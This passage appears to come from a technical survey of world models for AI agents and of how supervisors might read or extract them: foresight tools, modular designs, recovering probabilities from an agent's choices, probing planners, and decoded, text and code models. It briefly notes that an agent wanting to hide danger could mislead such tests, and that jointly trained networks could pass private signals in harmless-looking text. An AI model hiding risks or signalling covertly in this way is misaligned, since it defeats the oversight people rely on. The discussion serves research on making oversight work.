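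| Agent | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Tasks on which it used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

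Six of the nine agents did worse with access to perfect foresight, and the two that improved gained only one or two points on average. Many agents kept planning without making progress, while others misread the simulated outcome or lost track of the goal. Inaccurate predictions can't explain the poor results, because the foresight was perfect. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success on every task fell below the level reached without the tool. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, though hard tasks may have prompted more calls.

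GPT-5's results in two games were exceptions, improving from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The agents received instructions and demonstrations but no training in using the tool, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. In a separate test with questions about images, where the tool was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed for most models.

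Qian and colleagues also saw agents use the tool to confirm a guess they had already made, and suggest that agents simulate several options and compare them. Some web agents have this comparison built into their program, which predicts the result of each of a few proposed actions and picks the action with the best score. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports gains from several systems of this kind. One of them, WAC, has the agent propose new actions when none of the predicted results looks good enough. Another, WebDreamer, performed worse as it predicted further ahead.

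Separate predictors can also be checked against each other. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) uses several independently trained predictors to compare a robot's candidate actions, and takes their disagreement into account.

### LeCun's modular design

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* contains the best-known proposal for keeping the parts separate. In the design's planning mode, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts what they would lead to, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the cost. One part of the cost module is hard-wired, so training can't change it, and another part learns to predict future costs. The design also has a faster mode, in which a policy reacts without planning.

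This design is attractive for safety because each decision comes with an explanation. For example, a robot might take the long route because its world model predicted a bump on the short one and its cost module scored that bump as bad. But this explanation is correct only if the module called "world model" does nothing except model the world. Critics object that LeCun assumes without argument that the modules will keep separate roles through training.

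Joint training could break the separation between world model and policy. Suppose the actor reads a latent state of 300 numbers, and engineers train the whole system to earn reward. The world model could learn to encode "take the short route" in one of those numbers, and the actor could learn to act on it. A diagram of the system would still show two modules, but part of the policy would be inside the world model. In tests by He and colleagues, MuZero's model suited its current policy best, which suggests that a milder version of this happens in practice.

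Defenders reply that engineers can train the world model with its own loss and an algorithm suited only to prediction, and can then use their knowledge of that training to reason about the model. They also argue that a system that already plans by explicit search has less need for a hidden planner inside one of its modules. The first argument is stronger, but it is an argument for separate training and gives little reassurance if engineers train everything jointly. The second is speculative, because some internal planning might help a module do its job, for instance when a world model has to predict what people will do.

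### What freezing and blocking gradients secure

Engineers can enforce part of the boundary between model and policy directly. They can freeze the world model's weights, or they can block gradients so that the policy's loss doesn't change those weights. With gradients blocked, the world model still learns from its own prediction loss. DWELL combines the two methods by freezing the world model while the policy practises on predicted states, then updating the world model on new real experience.

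Blocking gradients rules out the hidden signal described above, as long as the world model's own loss doesn't reward it, but the policy can still influence the model through the training data. Suppose the warehouse trained its model on trips where a coin toss chose the route, and the model estimates a 0.2 chance of a bump on the short route. The robot's policy then gets a camera that the world model lacks, and learns to take the short route mostly when the aisle is clear, as the dispatcher did. If engineers retrain the model on these new trips alone, its estimate will fall to 0.04, even though no gradient has passed from the policy to the model.

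Freezing the model would have kept its estimate at 0.2, which is correct for a robot that always takes the short route. Anyone with access to the weights can easily verify that they haven't changed. But a frozen model doesn't learn when the world changes. If the aisle becomes busy three-quarters of the time instead of half, the true risk rises to 0.3 and the model still gives 0.2. Freezing also preserves any effects joint training has already had on the weights. If the model shares an image encoder with the policy, engineers have to freeze the encoder too, or the model's predictions will shift as the encoder's outputs change.

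Freezing the world model can also limit how much the policy improves. When Li, Bai and colleagues froze DWELL's world model after its initial training, the agent at first performed about as well as the version with regular updates. It then stopped improving in both Sokoban and FrozenLake, while the updated version continued to improve. They think the policy had moved into situations that were rare in the frozen model's training data. Freezing doesn't prevent model exploitation either, because the errors that the policy exploits are never corrected.

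## Recovering a world model from a trained policy

Many capable agents are model-free, meaning that they are trained to learn a policy, and often a value function, but no explicit world model. Yet an agent that does well at many different tasks presumably knows something about the effects of its actions. Researchers have tried to recover that knowledge by studying the agent's choices and by examining the numbers inside its network.

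### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent's choices can be enough to recover a world model. The proof applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent takes a goal as input. A basic goal is to reach a given state or take a given action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of basic goals in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of basic goals in it. An either-or goal offers alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them.

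The agent may do worse than the best policy, within a limit set by its failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time and δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of limit a regret bound.

For any such agent that does not choose its actions at random, the policy fixes an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

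|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The theorem places no conditions on how engineers built or trained the agent.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose we want to know the chance that the warehouse robot bumps a worker on the short route, and the robot can also flash a green or a red light. For some number k, we give it an either-or goal:

- Flash green, then make ten trips by the short route and bump someone on at most k of them.
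- Flash red, then make ten trips by the short route and bump someone on more than k of them.

The light commits the robot to one alternative, so we can stop it there, before it makes any trips. A competent robot picks whichever alternative is more likely to succeed. We repeat the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, note the smallest k for which the robot flashes green, and divide by ten. If the true risk is 0.2, a perfect robot chooses as follows:

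| k | Chance of at most k bumps | Chance of more than k bumps | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Red |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Green |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Green |

The robot switches at k = 2, so the estimate is 0.2. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose any alternative that is at least half as likely as the better one. It could flash green at k = 1, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.1. It could not flash green at k = 0.

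The error bound comes from the same reasoning. Over N trips, the number of bumps averages NP, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1−P)). Richens and colleagues show that the switch can't be further from the average than this standard deviation divided by √(1−δ). Dividing by N shows that the error in the probability is at most √(P(1−P)/(N(1−δ))). Each trip adds two basic goals, one for taking the route and one for the result, and the light adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. Substituting for N gives the bound in the theorem.

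### How accurate the recovered model is

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.10 at n = 51 (25 trials) and 0.05 at n = 201 (100 trials), so halving the bound takes four times as many trials. An agent that often fails may still reveal a good deal if it can handle deep goals. With δ = 0.75 and n = 201, the bound is 0.10, the same as for a perfect agent at n = 51.

These figures overstate the error for a perfect agent, which switches exactly at the median number of successes. The median is always within 1 of the average, so with 25 trials the error is at most 1/25, or 0.04.

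The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If P = 0.001 and n = 51, it allows an error of about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Even a perfect agent would yield an estimate of zero, because the chance of 25 trips without a bump is 0.999²⁵, or about 0.975, so the robot flashes green at k = 0. It would take 693 trips, and so a goal of depth 1,387, for at least one bump to become more likely than none. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited goal depth or some failures may not have to learn certain rare transitions at all. This is a serious gap for a supervisor because many of the worst accidents are rare.

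### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

In this theorem, a myopic agent pursues only goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices do not limit what the transition probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to identify the action most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. For example, a robot whose goal is to avoid a bump on its next trip takes the safer long route whether the short route's risk is 0.2 or 0.9.

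The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, and the probability of a given next state could be anything from 0 to 1. A myopic agent may still contain a world model, but its success isn't evidence of one. Sequential goals are different because the agent has to compare long runs of events, and the better choice depends on the probabilities.

This also helps explain why MuZero's model did badly when He and colleagues tested it with other policies. MuZero trains for one reward, so it is not a general agent of the kind the theorem covers.

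### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

They used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares unbroken runs. In the warehouse, we could offer the robot a choice between bumping someone on a single trip and making s trips in a row without a bump. If the risk of a bump is 0.2 per trip, a perfect robot prefers seven safe trips (probability 0.21) to the single bump, but prefers the bump to eight safe trips (probability 0.17). From those two choices alone, we can work out that the risk is between 0.188 and 0.204.

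The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with more experience and, up to a point, with deeper goals:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore δ = 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing. Recovery still worked on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The worst-case assumption therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

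The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, but each agent had learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment is a good test of the procedure, though it doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a large network trained only to act.

### The world's model or the agent's

The first row of the table covers agents with 500 steps of experience, whose own world models were poor. The error stayed near 0.155 however deep the goals were, probably because the procedure was recovering the agents' beliefs, including their mistakes.

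The theorem is about the real environment and assumes that the agent succeeds in it. Richens and colleagues say that they do not aim to recover the model the agent uses to choose its actions. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model. The two assumptions can lead to very different readings of the same choices. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the risk on the short route is 0.05. It then expects ten trips without a bump with probability 0.60 and flashes green at k = 0, which yields a risk estimate of zero. That estimate roughly matches the robot's belief but is dangerously below the warehouse's actual risk of 0.2. The supervisor can't tell from the choices alone which assumption holds.

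The theorem also does not show that any part of the agent is a world model. A lookup table that listed the right first action for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, although no part of the table would predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### What a supervisor could get from this

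Several AI safety proposals need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans, but people may be unable to build one for an environment the agent understands better than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became better at long tasks, which is when oversight matters most. It would be easy to read, since it would consist of probabilities of named events, and could be used to evaluate any policy.

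The conditions are hard to meet in practice. To measure the bump risk, we had to ask the robot to pursue a goal that involved bumping people. A robot that was trained to refuse such goals, or that wanted to hide the danger, would flash green every time, and we would estimate the risk as zero. Both robots violate the competence assumption, but we could not detect this from their answers.

As with value-equivalent models, someone also has to name each hazard in advance, even one the agent already knows about. Even with every state named, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 trials and an efficient search for the switch, each probability takes about seven questions to estimate, for a total of about 14,000. A maze with 625 states and 5 actions has almost 2 million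 probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the theorem's assumptions. The new proofs cover agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or question would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but nothing about the environment could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also proves that comparisons between unbroken runs are enough for agents that do not randomise. The agent then has to be competent at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

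The theorem's extension to partly hidden environments does not show that a real robot with a few cameras must know what happens outside their view. The extension holds even if the agent sees the same thing in every state, because the goals refer to the true states. Apart from the first choice, the agent can satisfy these goals as well as possible by moving at random, since it has unlimited time, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know the hidden dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

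### Certifying one transition at a time

A theorem that requires competence at every goal up to a given depth is hard to apply to real agents, which are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that the problem gets worse with depth. Suppose an agent that follows a fixed rule in each state achieves 95% of the best possible success rate on some goal. If it must achieve that goal 14 times, returning to the start each time, its relative success rate falls to at most 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Any such imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard if the goals are deep enough.

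Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their questions compare neighbouring exact counts, such as exactly one bump in ten trips against exactly two. With a risk of 0.2, a perfect robot prefers two bumps to one, which implies a risk of at least 2/11. It also prefers two bumps to three, which implies a risk of at most 3/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 2.5/11, or about 0.23. For an imperfect agent, the limits are wider. The procedure certifies the transition if the true probability lies between them, and over N trials the error is then at most

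[ 1/(2(N+1)) + δP(1−P) ] / (1−2δ)

for δ below ½. With 100 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.008, compared with 0.050 from the bound of Richens and colleagues. The advantage depends on a low failure rate, because the term with δ in it does not shrink as N grows. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 trials, the new bound is 0.032 and the older one is 0.017.

The test requires the true probability, or a very good estimate of it, before it can certify anything, so a supervisor can't use it to find out how dangerous the short route is. If the supervisor already knows the danger, perhaps from a simulator, the test is a useful way to check before deployment whether the robot's choices are consistent with it.

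In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure certified fewer than half of the randomly sampled transitions in three of four settings. At δ = 0.01, it certified 26% with 25 trials and 7.3% with 100 trials. At δ = 0.15, it certified 53.5% with 25 trials and 40.2% with 100 trials. In a larger maze, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with explicit models.

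Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, since a bad choice could come from a wrong model or from bad planning. They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, its behaviour looks competent under some false model of the world. For example, the robot that always flashes green makes perfect choices in a warehouse where nobody ever gets bumped, so a supervisor who assumes that the robot is competent will infer that model of the warehouse.

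### Reading a model from the network's activations

Researchers with access to the network can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They have several methods, which support different conclusions:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to predict a fact from the activations | The activations contain the information |
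| Intervention | Changes the activations and observes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on what was changed |
| Reverse engineering | Traces how the weights produce the activations | How the network computes the information |

Probing can work when questioning fails, for instance when an agent knows how the world works but plans badly. It also doesn't require the agent to accept new goals. But the researcher still has to choose what to look for, and Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the trained probe. Most probes also recover a state, such as a ball's position, whereas a world model has to predict where the ball will go next.

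*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied probes and interventions to IRIS and DIAMOND, two explicit world models, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes read the game state almost as well as more flexible probes, and interventions confirmed that the models use this information. This is encouraging for legibility, but finding the game state in these networks was unsurprising because they were trained to predict.

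*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent whose network learned Sokoban without an explicit world model. For each square of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself, so the network had worked out much of this before it moved. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

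To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one, then altered the agent's activations to try to make it prefer the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own path and 56% to 81% for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34% of the time on average. The agent therefore forms plans and acts on them, and it seems to drop plans that turn out to be blocked.

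The probes recover the agent's plan, which includes what it intends to do and where the boxes will go as a result. This prediction already depends on the policy, so the plan is not yet a separate world model. A supervisor could use it to see a bad move coming, but not to find out what would happen after a different move. The warning can come early, since Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that one network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

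Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a model-free agent on the game Crafter, changed one detail of a state at a time, and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. They conclude that the value function forms an implicit world model. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, because a value estimate can respond correctly to a detail without the network predicting any next state. As Grimm and colleagues showed, very different models of the world can give the same values.

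The best evidence for a transition model inside a model-free agent comes from reverse engineering. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban network whose activations form 96 grids, or channels, laid over the board. In some channels, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square in a particular direction. Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the transition function and stays the same regardless of the agent's plan. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path and then erase it backwards, so that another route can replace it.

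Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by wiping the stored values of different channels. Wiping the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and wiping a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%. Wiping the 37 channels that don't carry paths lowered it by only 10.5%. They also used the account to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

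Sokoban is an easy case because its rules are simple and deterministic and the network's channels line up with the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. The work is also slow. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and could not interpret 21 of them. Engineers who expect to need a readable model can avoid much of this work by training a decoder alongside it.

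## Readable world models: decoded images, text and code

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into something a person can read, usually a picture. Engineers can also build a world model that predicts in words, or have a language model write the world model as a program. In most published tests, making world models readable has reduced performance only slightly. Readable predictions can still mislead, in ways that differ between images, text and code.

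### Pictures decoded from latent states

MuZero's training gives its latent states no reason to be readable. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder and penalised the difference between its pictures and the real observations, both for the current state and for five predicted steps. The full loss was

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · L_decoder + λ_c · L_consistency

The last term is a self-predictive loss, of the kind that helped MuZero on new Procgen levels. The researchers used it for the three Atari games but not for the two board games. For comparison, they trained a second agent on each game with the same settings but λ_d set to zero.

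| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go on a 9×9 board (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku, or five in a row (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An Elo lead of 89 means winning about five games in eight, but this lead is probably noise. When Guei and colleagues tried other values of λ_d and λ_c in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend. The decoder seems to have made little difference to the strength of play, but it did make training less stable. With a large λ_d, the decoder's loss sometimes spiked and damaged both the play and the decoded images.

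The decoded images were mostly accurate for familiar positions. Stones in the board games were in the right places, and most Atari objects had the right outlines, although the Breakout ball was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. For positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered, the decoder added blurry stones that were not on the board and left out bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball.

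The decoded images also blurred in long rollouts. Board game images were clear for the first few steps but blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects degraded most, and the images diverged from the real game once rollouts exceeded the five steps used in training.

Decoded boards were also blurry for impossible states. MuZero's search does not have access to the game's rules, so in Gomoku it also explored moves onto occupied points and moves made after a player had already won. The blur could help a supervisor notice when the model is predicting states unlike those it was trained on.

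### Why a clear picture may not show what the planner uses

The decoder and the planner both read the latent state, but they can use different parts of it. Guei and colleagues found good evidence of this in Breakout, where the quality of the decoded pictures was almost unrelated to how well the agents played. With λ_d at 15 or below, the pictures were mostly wrong, and the agents scored between 351 and 384. With λ_d at 25 or above, the pictures were much better, and the agents scored between 331 and 367.

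The decoded Breakout image, for example, leaves out the ball, even though an agent that scores 359 points almost certainly keeps track of it. The ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so omitting it barely increases the decoder's loss, which measures pixel error and ignores how much the ball matters for planning.

Predicted values can also be accurate when the decoded images are blurry. In Gomoku, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, although the decoded boards no longer made sense. The planner also doesn't depend on any single state, because the search averages values over many states. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 predicted states gave much smaller errors than using a single value, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. Averaging has limits, however, and scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search ran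 to thousands of simulations.

A decoder can draw things that the latent state does not contain. Suppose a worker stood at the packing bench in 99% of the warehouse's training images. A decoder that always draws a worker there will be right 99% of the time, even if the latent state holds no information about the bench. A supervisor would see a sharp picture of a worker, but the planner would be using a latent state with no information about that worker. To find out whether the worker affects the robot's choice, engineers would have to alter the latent state and see whether the choice changes, as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban.

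### Predicting the next state in words

A text world model predicts a web page, a program's output or a customer's reply. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* arranges such models by how formally they describe states. Free prose is easy for a language model to write, but it does little to keep the description complete or consistent. A structured record, such as a list of objects with their properties, makes gaps easier to spot.

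Text has an advantage over decoded pictures. If a model works one step at a time and receives only its own earlier text, everything it carries forward is in that text, where anyone can read it. The reasons for each prediction are still hidden in the network's weights. The advantage weakens if engineers train the model and the policy together for reward, because the two networks could learn to use harmless-looking phrases as private signals.

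A text model can write out the whole next state or only what changed. For the warehouse, a full state might be "robot in aisle 3 with parcel 17, worker at the bench, forklift in the loading bay", while the change would be "robot moved from aisle 2 to aisle 3".

Predicting full states works very well in small worlds with fixed rules. In *From Word to World*, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model predicted 98.6% of next states exactly in ScienceWorld, close to its result in ALFWorld. About 20,000 recorded runs were enough for such environments, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did nearly as well. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, exact accuracy was only 70.6%, but this understates how well the model did because the same state can be worded in several ways. Predicting the output of software tools was much harder, with an exact accuracy of 49%, and the model was still improving after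 160,000 examples.

A web page can run to thousands of words, and a click may change only a few of them, so several web agents predict just the change instead of the full page. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, descriptions of changes were about as useful as full pages for comparing actions over short horizons in tests with WebDreamer, but the descriptions lost accuracy fastest as plans got longer.

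One likely reason is that anything missing from a description of changes is treated as unchanged. If the model omits that the worker has stepped into aisle 3, its next prediction starts from an empty aisle. A full description has to say where the worker is, which gives a reader a chance to notice the mistake. DynaWeb, another web agent, combines the two by predicting the change and then applying it to the old page to produce a complete new one.

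Both kinds of model get worse over long horizons. As a remedy, Wang, Gao and colleagues gave a model the whole sequence of actions and trained it to write out the intermediate events in a fixed structure before stating the result. Ten steps ahead, this beat the best method that worked directly from the raw history by 12.3% in ScienceWorld and 9.3% in the company simulation. In Jericho, another set of text adventures, it cut the error by nearly 30%. A person can also check the written path for a collision, which is impossible with a model that gives only the result.

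Real observations help even more when the environment is hard to predict. *From Word to World* reports that GPT-4o's replay ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when rollouts began with real search results.

Important errors can be hard to notice in fluent text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes predictions that are close to the true page in wording and meaning but omit the product the agent was supposed to buy. A person who skims such a page will probably miss the omission, because the page reads as well as the correct one.

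### World models written as programs

Written as a program, the part of the warehouse model that depends on the route could look like this:

```
if route == "short":
    p_delivery, p_bump = 0.9, 0.2
else:
    p_delivery, p_bump = 0.8, 0.0
```

A manager with no training in machine learning can read these lines and change the bump risk by editing one number. A careful reader can also tell whether the program has a rule about forklifts, whereas nobody can be sure that a neural network lacks one.

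Language models now write these programs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five games. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, decide when the game is over and award the points. The system turned every recorded move into tests, such as whether the program computed the same next board as the record. When a test failed, the system sent the error message to Gemini and asked it to repair the program. The system kept several versions of the program and mostly repaired those that passed many tests or had been repaired few times. It stopped when every test passed or the budget of calls ran out.

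*Mind-Studio* (2026) repairs its programs in a similar way. It replays a separate set of recorded data, returns up to 20 mismatches to the language model and prompts it for a local patch, for at most three rounds.

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them before. In the five games without hidden information, the programs were correct, and search played about as well with them as with the real game code. Search with the programs also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in all five of those games, and matched or beat it in nine of the ten overall.

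This is good evidence that a readable model can support strong play. It doesn't show that code is better than a neural world model, because the opponent had no separate model and no search program. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found a similar gap in Connect Four, where a program with search won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written it. The language model calls for all the paper's experiments cost about $2.

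Games with hidden cards were harder, because the program must also infer what the other player could be holding. In gin rummy, even after 500 calls to Gemini, the program predicted fewer than 80% of held-out moves correctly, and its guesses about hidden information passed only about 54% of their tests. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's long scoring procedure was the main difficulty. The program still beat Gemini, but mainly because Gemini played so badly that it often forfeited.

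### Where programs fail

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín modified a small board game so that the player with more material won if the game reached its move limit. This tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak passed all its tests on random games and was right about at least 98% of the states that its planner visited. That planner won 40.4% of its games against a planner with the true rules, while two planners with the true rules split their games almost evenly.

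The paper gives a formula for the expected harm when the tests consist of N random games:

danger = cost in play × (1 − rarity)^N

Here the win rate drops by 0.091, and the tiebreak occurs in 2.5% of games. With 20 test games, the chance that none of them shows the tiebreak is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the expected loss in win rate is 0.055. With 200 games, the chance falls to 0.6% and the expected loss is close to zero. Rarer events need many more tests. If a warehouse hazard occurs on one trip in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random trips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

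Aguilar Martín found that more examples did not repair the program. GPT-5.4 models correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. Stronger models may do better. Testing the program in situations the planner actually reaches did help. In another game, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. When a single game by a competent player replaced one of the 2,000 random test games, four checks failed and exposed the fault. This method requires a competent player that the tester already trusts.

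Noise causes a different problem, because tests that require an exact match penalize correct probabilities. Suppose the true bump risk is 0.2. A program that draws a bump with probability 0.2 on each trip matches the record only when both show a bump or neither does, so it matches with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. A program that never draws a bump matches 80% of the time. The tests therefore score the dangerous program higher, much as the losses that Voelcker and colleagues studied favor too little randomness.

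Lehrach and colleagues avoid this by treating chance as an extra player whose moves, such as dice rolls, are recorded. The program then only has to predict what follows from each roll. A warehouse has no such record of random events, so its engineers would have to score the program by the probability it gives to the recorded outcomes.

Perception limits programs too, since a rule about workers is useless if the program cannot locate them. Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Playing*, built PlaySmith, a system in which a language model writes a program from recordings of eight simple browser games. A small neural network finds the objects in each frame, and separate code, also written by the language model, tracks them from one frame to the next. PlaySmith then pairs each action with the movement that followed, so that the language model can distinguish what the player caused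 from what would have happened anyway. Without these pairs, the score for predicting the next frame's objects fell from 0.835 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect.

The finished program played better than the model that wrote it. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a controller that can read the game's internal state, PlaySmith with a DeepSeek model scored 0.299, while the same model scored 0.103 when it chose every move itself. The program was about 15 times faster per step, taking 0.29 seconds instead of 4.5. With GPT-6.1 Sol writing the program, the score rose to 0.706.

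However, its predictions didn't stay accurate for long. In Flappy Bird, 44% of rollouts were still entirely correct after five steps, and in half the games almost none were. The object detector mostly missed small or rare things, such as bullets, springs and moving platforms. Someone who reads the program will find a sensible rule for bullets but can't tell from it that the detector missed the bullet. Tong and colleagues did not find that more accurate detectors went with higher scores. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol had the least accurate detector but the best results.

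Open worlds are the hardest case. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* recommends code where the rules are fixed and someone can write them down, and neural language models where predictions depend on common sense or on the open-ended variety of the web. *Code World Model* (2026) combines a coding agent, which maintains the state of a visual world in a program, with a learned video model, which draws that world. The state stays readable, but a viewer who relies on the video may mistake details the video model invented for part of the state.

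### A plan for a readable model without an agent

These programs describe small games, but Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, argues that a model that captures much of science could also be readable and contain no agent with goals of its own. The hope is that people could consult such a model to learn, for example, how to understand neural networks fully, and so solve the problem of AI safety without first building a trustworthy agent. Reading it would be like studying a vast codebase and a textbook of new physics at once.

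Human working memory holds only a few items, yet people can understand economies and living bodies by chunking. They break a system into parts, understand each part, and then treat that part as a single unit. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a structure that allows this. On this view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, the parts of a system are roughly independent of one another once you know the system's high-level state.

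The next step is to find that structure by compression. Suppose a warehouse has 50 aisles that all work the same way, and the rule for an aisle takes 200 characters of Python. Writing the rule out for every aisle takes 10,000 characters. Writing it once and referring to it 50 times, at 10 characters each, takes 700. The shortest program therefore contains something very like the concept of an aisle, even though no one specified that concept in advance. Ruthenis wants to compress a huge and varied dataset this way, measuring program length in a language that people can read, such as Python.

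Python may be a poor language for describing the universe, and the shortest program might start by defining a better one that looks alien to us. Ruthenis replies that this definition also counts towards the program's length. A neural network would make the definition long, because every weight adds to the length. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that starts from ordinary Python, which a patient reader could follow.

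This is the most fragile part of the argument. If some part of the world is best predicted by a million unrelated numbers, the shortest program will contain all of them. Ruthenis accepts that the reply depends on the world having the right structure.

The plan does not require the search for the program to use symbols, only the result. Ruthenis agrees that earlier attempts to learn directly in symbolic form failed because such programs are hard to search for. The work divides into three subproblems:

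- Abstraction-learning means finding the high-level thing that many low-level measurements have in common, such as the worker behind a patch of pixels. Ruthenis thinks the theory is well developed.
- "Truesight" means recognising a known thing when it turns up in different data. A worker appears at different pixels in every frame, so no fixed rule from pixels to workers will do. Ruthenis has a concept of the solution but no formal version.
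- Dataset assembly means cutting raw data into samples that can be compared. This is almost untouched.

The subproblems depend on each other. Learning an abstraction requires many samples of the same thing, but collecting those samples requires recognising it, which requires the abstraction. Dataset assembly is supposed to break this circular dependency, so the plan depends heavily on its least developed part.

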